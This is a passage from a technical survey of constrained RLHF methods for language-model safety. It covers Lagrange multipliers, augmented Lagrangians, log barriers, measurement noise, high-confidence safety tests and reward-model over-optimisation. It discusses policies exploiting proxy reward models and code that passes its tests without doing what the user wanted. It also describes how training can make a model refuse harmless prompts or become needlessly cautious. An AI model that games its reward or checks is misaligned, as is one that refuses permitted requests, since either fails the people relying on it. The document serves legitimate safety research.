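| Relaxed limits, τ = 5 | 21.0% | 49.9% |

At similar refusal rates, limits on each example kept helpfulness a few points higher. Results also varied less between runs. With these limits, a cost model scored 96% of responses as harmless, with a spread of 2 points, compared with 78% and a spread of 30 points for the strict average limit.

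Separate multipliers had their clearest effect on the worst violations. In a task that ranked search results, the worst 5% of examples missed their limit by 2.4 on average with separate multipliers and by 120 with a single one. Neither tightening the average limit nor raising a fixed weight reduced these violations. When a 1-billion-parameter model had to decide whether to call a tool, ask a question or decline, it scored 78.5 out of 100 with separate multipliers and 74.8 with a limit on the average. It scored 80.1 with CPO, a relative of DPO that has no explicit limits.

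The gains did not always carry over to new examples. On the PKU-SafeRLHF data, separate limits changed the violations in training but hardly affected those on test prompts, so Hounie and colleagues switched to another dataset. On a general preference dataset, the method ordered 5% more of the training pairs correctly but no more of the test pairs.

The safety experiment mostly tests separate quadratic penalties, because the multipliers add little weight. In the notation used here, ρ was 2,000 and η was 1, and each multiplier was updated ten times, once per pass over the data. If a violation stayed at v, its multiplier would reach 10v, while the quadratic penalty would supply a weight of 2,000v. Relaxation with τ = 20 lowers the penalty coefficient from 2,000 to about 39, which probably explains most of the effect of relaxation.

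The augmented Lagrangian also did better than ordinary multipliers on the search-ranking task. Hounie and colleagues compared the two methods at several step sizes, using a score that equals 1 when the right passage always comes first. The augmented Lagrangian scored between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. Ordinary multipliers scored 0.711 at best and fell to 0.488 at a step size of 0.001.

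Hounie and colleagues correctly conclude that the augmented Lagrangian is less sensitive to the step size. But at a step size of η = 0.001, its multipliers barely move from zero, so the quadratic penalty must be enforcing the constraints almost entirely by itself. A run with η = 0 would measure what the multipliers add.

Storing one number per example takes little memory, and the method trained as fast as the alternatives. It would be harder to use in reinforcement learning, because the expected cost on a prompt has to be estimated from sampled responses. If a prompt produces harmful responses 10% of the time, an estimate from eight responses has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Many runs also use each prompt only once or twice, so its multiplier gets too few updates to settle.

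### Multipliers from a network

A network that predicts the multiplier from the prompt can share information between prompts and handle new ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this idea, under the name ALaM, for problems where each state has its own constraint. For a language model, a state could be the prompt alone or the prompt plus the text generated so far.

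Sharing also spreads mistakes between prompts. If a simple network computes λ(x) as a weighted sum of prompt features, and the features of two prompts have a similarity of 0.8, a gradient step that raises the multiplier on one prompt by 1 raises it on the other by 0.8. Suppose one prompt asks how to kill a person and the other how to kill a frozen program. An overshoot of 5 in the multiplier on the harmful prompt adds 4 to the multiplier on the harmless one, and the model may start refusing the harmless request even though its answers never violated the constraint. Separate multipliers would confine the overshoot to the harmful prompt.

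Existing methods for damping oscillation assume a single multiplier, so ALaM adds a quadratic penalty whose weight in each state, ρv(x), depends only on the violation in that state. The penalty does not pass through the network, so its effect cannot spread to other states. It also acts immediately, which reduces how much the slow multiplier has to correct.

ALaM also trains the network by regression towards a target value for each state, instead of pushing its output up for as long as a violation lasts. If both prompts are in the batch, the harmless one has a target near zero, and fitting that target pulls its multiplier back down. This works only if the network can distinguish the two prompts. Otherwise it outputs an intermediate multiplier for both, which is too high for the harmless prompt and too low for the other.

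ALaM combined with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in control tasks, was safer and earned more reward than leading alternatives. Noise in each prompt's estimated cost would be another difficulty in applying it to text.

### Log barriers

L3MS, a method that Dhillon, Shi and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, brings log barriers to language models. Hounie and colleagues cite it as an example of length control and class it with the methods that limit an average. With a barrier, the objective becomes

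maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + μ log(d − E[C(x, y)])

The barrier acts as a weight of μ / (d − E[C]) on the cost. With μ = 0.1, the weight rises from 0.2 when the slack is 0.5 to 10 when the slack is 0.01. Because no multiplier has to build up or unwind, the barrier avoids the lag that makes multipliers oscillate, but it leaves some slack unused. In the three-response example, a μ of about 0.016 leaves the harmful answer at 19% instead of the permitted 20%.

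In the same example, the reference model gives the harmful answer exactly 20% of the time, so the logarithm is already minus infinity when training begins. A developer could avoid this by starting with a loose threshold and tightening it, or by first training the model to be safe.

Sampling noise causes the same failure later. If the true rate of harm is 8% and the limit is 10%, about a quarter of batches of 64 responses will show a rate above the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. The usual fix is to replace the logarithm with a straight line once the slack falls below some small value δ. Beyond that point the barrier is a linear penalty with coefficient μ/δ, so it no longer keeps the policy inside the limit. Barriers work better for limits on length than for limits on learned harm, because a program can count tokens exactly and a developer can easily find a starting model whose responses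 are short enough.

### Choosing a scheme

There is almost no direct evidence on how augmented Lagrangians perform with learned rewards. Hounie and colleagues used exact supervised losses, and ALaM comes from general reinforcement learning. The closest test is Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run. Its extrapolated updates resemble an augmented Lagrangian with a small ρ, but its baseline was deliberately unstable.

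For a limit on an average learned cost, a single multiplier with a proportional term is therefore a sensible default. It provides most of what an augmented Lagrangian would, and it takes one more line of code than the ordinary update. The other schemes suit more particular cases:

| Scheme | Number of constraints | Hardness of the requirement | Effect of noise | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
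| One learned multiplier per limit | A few | Holds on average | Partly averages out over batches | One number per limit |
| Fixed hinge on the mean | One or two, since each needs its own ρ | Holds on average if ρ is large enough | Switches the whole penalty on and off | Trial runs to choose ρ |
| Hinge on each response | A few | Aims at every response but never quite gets there | Averages out, but scoring errors near zero matter | Trial runs to choose ρ |
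| Multiplier and quadratic penalty per example | Thousands, on a fixed dataset | Aims at every training example, with optional relaxation | Severe unless the violations are exact | One number per example |
| Multiplier network | One per prompt, including new prompts | Aims at every prompt that the network can tell apart | Severe without many responses per prompt | A second network to train |
| Log barrier | A few, all satisfied at the start | Holds on average, with some slack unused | Severe close to the limit | A feasible starting model and a schedule for μ |

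## Working with noisy and expensive measurements

The performance of any of these schemes on a language model depends largely on how well it handles measurement error. Classical methods assume smooth functions that can be evaluated exactly and with little compute. In fine-tuning, the functions are only partly smooth, and measuring them is noisy and takes a lot of compute.

### Gradients from sampled text

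Text is discrete, so a score has no gradient with respect to the response itself. The expected score still changes smoothly with the policy's weights, because the probabilities of responses do, but sampled estimates of its gradient vary widely.

Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer, with cost 1, with probability p, and otherwise gives a safe answer, with cost 0. A single weight θ sets p = σ(θ), so the expected cost is p and its slope in θ is p(1 − p). At p = 0.1 the slope is 0.09. The policy gradient estimated from one response is 0.9 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is safe. This estimate has a standard deviation of 0.27, three times the slope.

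At p = 0.01 the standard deviation is ten times the slope. At that rate, just over half of batches of 64 responses contain no harmful response, so those batches provide almost no information about how to reduce harm. Subtracting a baseline barely helps. The cost gradient therefore becomes noisier relative to its size as training makes harm rarer.

### Policies that are still changing

Each evaluation requires the policy to write a response and one or more networks to score it. In Bertsekas's small example, the augmented Lagrangian method took seven rounds. At 100 policy steps per round, that would be 700 steps, almost nine times as many as Han's whole run. Measuring small violations precisely takes even more computation. The third round of the worked example left a violation of 0.001. If the constrained quantity has a standard deviation of 2 across responses, estimating its mean with a standard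 error of 0.001 takes four million responses.

Fine-tuning therefore updates λ long before the policy has adapted to the last change. Suppose λ has already reached its correct value of 1.5, but the policy needs 40 more steps to adapt, during which the violation falls steadily from 1 to 0. With a step size of 0.05, λ overshoots by 1.0 in that time because the policy adapts slowly.

Critics are also unreliable early in training. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained the small language model GPT-2 with several constraints. They found that the critics' early errors could make a violated constraint look satisfied, or the reverse, which pushed the multipliers the wrong way. They replaced the critics' predictions with the sampled responses' actual scores.

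Another approach is to run the inner loop on the multiplier λ instead. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat constrained reinforcement learning as a special case of training against the worst choice in a set. Before each policy step, their algorithm takes several steps towards the worst choice, which in the constrained case is a value of λ. They prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point at a rate of 1/√K after K policy steps.

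The proof requires an objective that curves in λ, but the Lagrangian is linear in λ. If λ is capped, maximising the Lagrangian fully over λ gives a fixed hinge penalty. Subtracting λ²/(2ρ) adds the required curvature, but the same maximisation then gives a quadratic penalty. The proof therefore does not directly cover the ordinary multiplier method.

### How noise biases each scheme

With a standard deviation of 2 across responses, the mean cost of 64 independent responses has a standard error of 2/√64 = 0.25. A multiplier term, λ(Ĉ − d), is linear in the measured mean Ĉ, so positive and negative errors cancel over many batches. A hinge or a square does not let them cancel:

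| True mean cost minus d | Average measured difference | Average hinge (correct value) | Average squared hinge (correct value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.02 (0) | 0.005 (0) |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 (0) | 0.03 (0) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 (0.25) | 0.12 (0.06) |

In the second row, the policy meets the constraint exactly, but half the batches exceed the threshold by chance and incur a penalty, while the other half receive no bonus to offset it.

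This bias changes the final policy. If the correct multiplier is 1.5, a hinge with ρ = 20 has to be active in 7.5% of batches, which happens when the true mean cost is about 0.36 below the threshold. With ρ = 2, it has to be active in 75% of batches, and the mean cost settles about 0.17 above the threshold. Without noise, both coefficients would give the same policy.

A hinge on each response, as in RePO, avoids this bias because it applies to single scores before averaging.

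### Squared violations need two batches

The gradient of the quadratic penalty (ρ/2)v² is ρv∇v, and the algorithm has to estimate both v and ∇v. If both estimates come from the same batch, their errors are correlated. A batch with too many harmful answers overstates the violation v and also gives a larger estimate of ∇v, so it gets too much weight in the update.

In the example with one weight, the average of the product is

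(v + (1 − p)/n) ∇v

for a batch of n responses. Suppose the limit is 10% and the true rate is exactly 10%, so the correct gradient is zero. A batch of 64 responses then pushes the policy as if 11.4% of its answers were harmful, and a batch of eight as if 21% were.

The standard solution is to estimate v and ∇v from two independent batches. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) do this in *Stochastic Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Method for Nonconvex Expectation Constrained Optimization* and prove that the product of the two estimates is then unbiased. Splitting a batch in half makes each estimate noisier, but a developer can avoid much of the added noise by weighting each response's cost gradient by the violation measured on all the other responses. With GRPO, that measurement should leave out the response's whole group, because responses to the same prompt tend to have similar costs.

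Independent batches remove the correlation but not the noise. Li and colleagues bound the standard deviation of a one-sample gradient by

√(3σ_r² + 3λ²σ_c² + 3ρ²σ_c²)

where σ_r and σ_c measure the noise in the reward and cost terms. With both equal to 1 and λ = 1.5, the bound is 17.6 at ρ = 10 and 173 at ρ = 100. Keeping the noise at the same level after this increase in ρ would take almost a hundred times as many samples.

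The augmented Lagrangian also cuts off the constraint's weight at zero, using max(0, λ + ρv). With λ = 1.5, ρ = 10 and a true violation of zero, a standard error of 0.25 in the measured violation v gives λ + ρv a standard deviation of 2.5. The cut-off sets negative values to zero, which raises the average weight from 1.5 to 1.9.

The multiplier can correct this error because its update is linear in the measured violation. It falls to about 0.9, which returns the average weight to 1.5 and keeps the mean cost at the threshold. At ρ = 100, however, noise produces an average weight of about 10 even when λ is zero. Since λ cannot go lower, the mean cost drops to about 0.3 below the threshold. An augmented Lagrangian with a moderate ρ is therefore less sensitive to noise than a pure penalty, but this advantage disappears when ρ is large.

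### The projection at zero

Noise also biases λ upward when its correct value is at or near zero, because the update max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)) lets λ rise after a batch with an unusually high cost but stops it from falling below zero after one with an unusually low cost.

Suppose the true mean cost stays 0.1 below the threshold, so the correct λ is zero. If the cost estimates have a standard error of 0.25, λ still averages about 0.19η, which is only 0.01 at η = 0.05. The classical augmented Lagrangian update uses η = ρ, and with ρ = 10 the average is 1.9, which makes the policy needlessly cautious. When the correct λ is several times larger than its random fluctuations, the projection rarely changes λ and the bias is negligible.

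### Better measurements for the multiplier

A better estimate of the mean cost reduces most of these errors. The multiplier update needs only the scores, not their gradients, so a developer can generate extra responses for it without training on them. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, averaging over 400 responses gives a standard error of 0.1. Using a separate batch for the multiplier update also keeps λ independent of the responses in the next policy step.

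**Averaging over recent batches** reuses existing responses, but some come from older policies. If the measurement averages the last eight batches and the cost is falling by 0.1 per step, the average is 0.35 too high. This delay makes oscillation more likely.

**Smaller steps on λ** have a similar effect. With η = 0.05 and a standard error of 0.25, noise moves λ by about 0.125 over 100 updates, which is small compared with a correct value of 1.5. Halving η halves this random movement but doubles the time λ needs to respond to a real violation. Moskovitz and colleagues kept momentum at 0.1 or below because higher values made the multipliers "sticky", so they stayed high too long after the policy had met a constraint. They also passed each multiplier through a sigmoid, which keeps its weight between 0 and 1.

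**A safety margin** allows for noise by setting the training threshold below the real one. If the final check uses 64 responses, a one-sided margin at 95% confidence is 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.41. The resulting loss in the best achievable objective is roughly the multiplier times the margin, so at λ = 1.5 a margin of 0.41 reduces the objective by about 0.6. With 4,000 responses, the margin falls to about 0.05 and the loss to 0.08.

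### What stochastic theory covers

A separate body of theory studies augmented Lagrangians for objectives and constraints that an algorithm can only sample. Its main results count the samples needed to bring the violation and the remaining gradient below an error of ε. Bollapragada and Kumar (2026), in *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization*, survey these counts. The last column shows what happens when a developer wants a tenfold smaller error:

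| Problem and method | Samples needed, up to constants | Increase for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, several methods | ε⁻² | 100 times |
| Nonconvex, sequential quadratic programming | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Nonconvex, augmented Lagrangian of Li and colleagues | ε⁻⁵ | 100,000 times |
| Nonconvex, earlier proximal-point methods | ε⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 times |

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Solving Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints Efficiently*, give an expected convergence rate and a high-probability bound for a convex method in the augmented Lagrangian family. The nonconvex counts are for first-order conditions, which a saddle point of the training objective can also satisfy. Bollapragada and Kumar add a curvature condition to rule out such points. Their guaranteed count rises to about ε⁻¹⁰ if the gradient and curvature tolerances are both ε.

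*A Fletcher's Augmented Lagrangian-Based Stochastic First-Order Method for Nonconvex Equality-Constrained Optimization* (2026) describes a momentum-based method that needs about ε⁻³ gradient samples and ε⁻⁵ constraint measurements in the worst case. Measuring how far the policy is from the limit can therefore take far more samples than finding a direction of improvement. These worst-case counts don't predict the length of a real run, but they support using larger batches for λ than for the policy.

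In both Li and colleagues and Bollapragada and Kumar, each round solves the inner problem approximately, measures the violation on fresh samples and then raises ρ. The multiplier update has a cap γ:

λ ← λ + min(ρ, γ / |v̂|) v̂

where v̂ is the measured violation. No single update can move λ by more than γ, however noisy v̂ is. (This is the version for equality constraints; inequalities need an extra slack variable.) Both papers recommend about 1/ε² fresh samples for v̂.

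Their theorems do not require that many samples. Bollapragada and Kumar's bound on the number of rounds holds even if each multiplier update uses one sample, because the cap keeps λ bounded and the rising ρ enforces the constraint. They acknowledge that the analysis resembles that of a penalty method and does not capture the benefits of the multiplier. In their experiments they removed the cap, and the method performed well. Li and colleagues likewise call the classic multiplier update a key to performing well in practice, although their bound on the number of rounds does not depend on how accurately they measure v̂. The case for multipliers under noise therefore rests on experiments and the argument about linearity, not on these theorems.

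Li and colleagues allow inexact inner solutions but require the remaining gradient to be small on average. They note that nobody can check this during a run, because it is an expectation, so they rely on the proven convergence rate of the inner solver. A condition on the average also permits an occasional very bad run. Bollapragada and Kumar offer a version where each solution meets the tolerance with a chosen probability, which is more useful to a developer who can do only one run. *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) also proves bounds that hold with high probability.

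The theorems assume a fixed sampling distribution, but a language model being fine-tuned generates its own responses, so the distribution changes with every update. This also complicates the inner solver of Li and colleagues, which reduces noise by evaluating the same sample at the old and new weights. For a language model, this would require reweighting each response by its probability under the old and new policies, which adds noise.

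The theorems also assume that the gradient of the squared violation is never small while the violation is large. In the one-weight example, a policy that gives harmful answers 99.9% of the time has a large violation but a cost slope of only 0.001. A starting model that almost always complies with harmful requests is close to this situation.

### High-confidence RLHF

A developer who cannot rely on convergence theorems can still test the finished model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines such a test with a safety margin during training, in a method called HC-RLHF.

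The idea comes from Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They define a Seldonian algorithm, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, by the condition

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns given data D, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable. The condition applies to the algorithm, not to any one model. If the whole procedure were repeated with new data, it would return an unacceptable model at most a fraction δ of the time.

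Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records from 43,303 students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In 200 simulated trials of insulin treatment, their algorithm never returned a policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm often did.

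HC-RLHF applies the same condition to the expected cost of a language model, with g = E[C(x, y)] − d:

1. The algorithm splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. It trains the policy to maximise reward, subject to the pessimistic constraint Ĉ + KS ≤ d, where S is the standard deviation of the cost scores.
3. The trained policy answers the m prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers.
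4. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the expected cost, Ĉ + tS/√m, where t comes from Student's t-distribution.
5. If the bound is at most d, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

The last step of the printed algorithm compares the bound with zero, which is correct only if the threshold d is zero. For any other threshold, the developer has to subtract d from the scores first.

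With B responses in a training batch, Chittepu and colleagues set the margin K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_m/√m, where t_B and t_m are the values of t for sample sizes B and m. They chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The margin must be larger than the test's own because training repeatedly adjusts the policy to look good on the training prompts.

At δ = 0.1, with 128 responses in a batch and 4,000 in the safety set, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 2, the training target is about 1.0 below the threshold, while the final test requires a margin of only 0.04, so a policy that meets the training constraint should pass the final test easily.

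**The training step.** HC-RLHF uses a learned multiplier and a simple policy gradient with two responses per prompt and no critic. Because the constraint includes a standard deviation, each response has an adjusted cost:

C + K(C² − 2C̄C) / (2S)

where C̄ is the mean cost. The extra term grows with the squared distance from the mean, so it penalises unusually safe responses as well as unusually harmful ones. With K = 0.5, making a response safer actually raises its adjusted cost once it is more than two standard deviations below the mean. To estimate C̄ and S, each of the four GPUs kept its 256 most recent costs, about eight steps' worth.

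HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, but the probability that a returned model is unsafe can be higher. If 100 training runs all produced policies slightly above the safety threshold, about ten might pass the test at δ = 0.1, and all ten would be unsafe. The test only limits how often unsafe policies pass, so training still has to produce safe ones.

The bound also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for 4,000 responses. Chittepu and colleagues give an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the costs. For costs between −10 and 10, its margin would be 0.34 instead of 0.04.

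Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 training examples, d = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 policies passed the safety test and also had acceptable costs on a large separate set. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would imply a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% limit set by δ. However, the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Because every policy passed, the experiment also did not show that the test can reject a bad one.

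A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with the method of Dai and colleagues on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 72,000 training examples and a safety set of 4,000. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, while the older method failed at −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per threshold is not enough to establish a failure rate. The older method is also trained to meet the threshold exactly, so chance alone can put it on the wrong side. The comparison would have been fairer if the older method had been given the same margin as HC-RLHF.

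They also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts:

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | HC-RLHF loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

With 100 prompts, the gains in helpfulness are clear, but the gains in harmlessness are close to what chance could produce. A stricter safety constraint should not by itself make answers more helpful. Part of the gain in helpfulness may come from HC-RLHF using a different policy gradient method instead of the original method's PPO.

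### How many samples a check needs

A developer can apply the same reasoning to a finished model without changing how it was trained. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the chance that n independent answers are all harmless is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 299. A developer who samples about 300 answers and finds none harmful can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless answers.

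Each harmful answer in the sample raises the number of answers needed. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 470 answers if one is harmful and about 630 if two are. If the limit applies to a mean cost instead of a rate, the number depends on the spread of the scores. With a standard deviation of 2, it takes about 1,100 answers to show that a policy whose measured mean is 0.1 below the threshold really meets it.

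These numbers hold for one model, chosen before the check. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 300 answers each and keeps one with no harmful answers. If every checkpoint has a true harm rate of 1%, and the tests are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gives no harmful answers in its test. To allow for 20 attempts, the developer can divide the 5% error rate by 20. A test with no harmful answers in 300 then supports only the claim that the harm rate is below 2%, and supporting a limit of 1% takes about 600 answers per checkpoint. Picking a checkpoint on one set of prompts and testing it once on 300 new ones is usually less work.

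The same problem arises when HC-RLHF returns no solution and the developer trains again. With ten attempts at δ = 0.1, the chance of accepting an unsafe model can reach 65%. The developer therefore needs to use a smaller δ for each further attempt, even when testing on a new safety set.

Ten answers to each of 30 prompts provide much less evidence than one answer to each of 300, because answers to the same prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together. The prompts also must resemble those the model will receive after release. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same, and that users may rephrase requests to evade safety training.

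All these bounds account for sampling error but not for error in the cost model. This matters especially for HC-RLHF, whose cost model learns only from comparisons, without the safety labels that fix the meaning of zero. Its test can show with high confidence that the mean score is below zero, but not how much harm that score represents. Safety labels alone do not prevent cost-model error, since the cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* learned from them and still passed some unsafe responses.

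## Limiting how far the reward model is optimised

An inaccurate cost model weakens one limit on the policy, but an inaccurate reward model can do more damage because training pushes the learned reward upwards throughout the run. Some constraints therefore limit how far training optimises the reward, either by bounding the policy's distance from the reference model or by capping the reward. To set such a limit, a developer has to know roughly when a higher learned reward stops reflecting better outputs.

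### The over-optimisation curve

Finding that point with human judges is expensive, since every checkpoint needs fresh judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. When they optimised responses from GPT-3 models against a proxy, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

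They optimised the proxy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling has a known KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

Let s be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold reward, measured as a gain over the initial model, followed these curves:

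best-of-n: s(a − bs)

reinforcement learning: s(a − b log s)

The constants a and b differ between the two curves and between reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The second formula probably fails very close to the initial model, where its slope is infinite.

Some algebra on these formulas shows what a badly placed limit costs. The share of the peak gain that remains depends only on how far the policy is from the peak, whatever a and b are:

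| KL divergence relative to the peak | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | Worse than the initial model |

The curves are flat near the peak, so the limit does not have to be exact. Under reinforcement learning, a limit that is too tight by a factor of four loses 15% of the gain, while one that is too loose by the same factor loses 39%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore choose the tighter limit.

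Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Any gain in the proxy reward then raises the gold reward by half as much, so the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data.

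Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the decline came later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A limit found with a small policy may therefore suit a larger one, although two sizes are weak evidence.

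The formula also suggests retraining the reward model during the run. If k rounds each cover a distance of s/k with a fresh reward model, the total gain is

s(a − b log s + b log k)

which is higher than before by bs log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for large k, since the gain would then grow without bound.

### The KL coefficient as a multiplier

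Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A larger penalty coefficient β raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. For gold reward, the penalty had the same effect as ending the run sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

If the penalty only chooses a stopping point, a constraint states the choice more directly:

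maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ d

The KL coefficient β is then the multiplier on this constraint. Daniel Ziegler and others introduced a controller in 2019 that adjusts β during training. In the form that Moskovitz and colleagues give, the update is

e = (KL − d)/d, clipped to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

β ← β(1 + Ke)

where K sets the speed. If the target d is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. With K = 0.1, β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes about 35 updates to double.

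This is close to a multiplier step on the logarithm of β. It changes β by the same percentage whether β is large or small, unlike the ln λ rule in *Safe RLHF*.

The clip stops one unusual batch from moving β far, but it also makes the controller respond the same way to a divergence of 60 as to one of 9. β can grow at most about fivefold over 80 updates, so in a short run its starting value matters almost as much as the target. Like any multiplier, β can also oscillate.

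**Estimating the divergence.** The usual estimate, the average log-ratio log π − log π_ref over sampled responses, is noisy when the two models are close. Take a prompt with two possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives 0.55 and 0.45. The true divergence is 0.005, but a single sample gives either 0.095 or −0.105. Another estimate is

u − 1 − log u, where u = π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x)

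This estimate has the same average and is never negative. In this example it is either 0.0044 or 0.0058, so its standard deviation is about 150 times smaller. The advantage shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference model, and with policy probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two estimates are about equally noisy.

A good estimate of the divergence does not always have a useful gradient. *DeepSeekMath* put the second estimate in the GRPO loss. On freshly sampled responses, differentiating this estimate gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Differentiating the plain log-ratio instead gives zero on average. To get the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), the developer can subtract β times the log-ratio from each response's reward and keep the less noisy estimate for updating β.

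Since 2025, many reasoning runs have dropped the KL penalty. They need less protection against a failing reward because their answers can be checked, and a correct sum remains correct however far the policy has moved. Solutions can also run to thousands of tokens, so even small changes add up to a large divergence, and a strong penalty would discourage new ways of solving problems. Without the penalty, the developer does not have to run the reference model. The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the check has gaps, as when a program passes its tests without doing what the user wanted.

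### Rare responses with a large false reward

A limit on KL divergence restricts how much probability moves, but not how much reward the move brings. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its responses over to one text that the reference model writes once in a million times, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats

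This figure is the same whether the reward model overrates the text by 1 or by 1,000. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.008, so the change raises the penalised reward once the text scores about 0.8 more than the average response.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. A tail is heavy if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows.

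The construction raises the share of responses that score above t to about 1/t. Those responses then add about 1 or more to the average reward, however large t is. The divergence depends on how rare they were under the reference model:

| Score t | Share above t in the new policy | Divergence if the reference share is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if the reference share is e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
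| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, more extreme responses give the same gain with less and less divergence. With the light tail, the divergence stays near one nat, and a limit on KL also limits the reward. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, the policy can reach a very high learned reward while its true quality is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

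Lowering β keeps improving the policy if the error is both light-tailed and independent of true quality; light tails alone do not make the reward safe to optimise. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). When r is true quality plus independent error, this factor is the product of one term for quality and one for error, so quality rises as it would without the error.

Kwa and colleagues also give a case in which strong optimisation brings no improvement because the error depends on the quality of the response. In their example, the error varies widely for responses of middling quality and is zero for very good and very bad ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest learned rewards still go to middling responses.

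They tested the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A gradient-based search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. A policy that produced the search's best text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, but its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13.35 nats because the chat model would almost never write that text.

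This search could not cover all possible texts, so a damaging one may still exist, but the results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual cause of over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the decline that Gao and colleagues measured probably came from dependence between error and quality. If so, a KL limit slows the decline but doesn't remove its cause.

The theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows only that bad policies with a small divergence exist. Training may not find them, since many other policies also have a high penalised reward. However, Kwa and colleagues suspect that holding the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler's controller does, is risky. In their toy model, a policy that has reached the target can still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and this makes its other responses worse.

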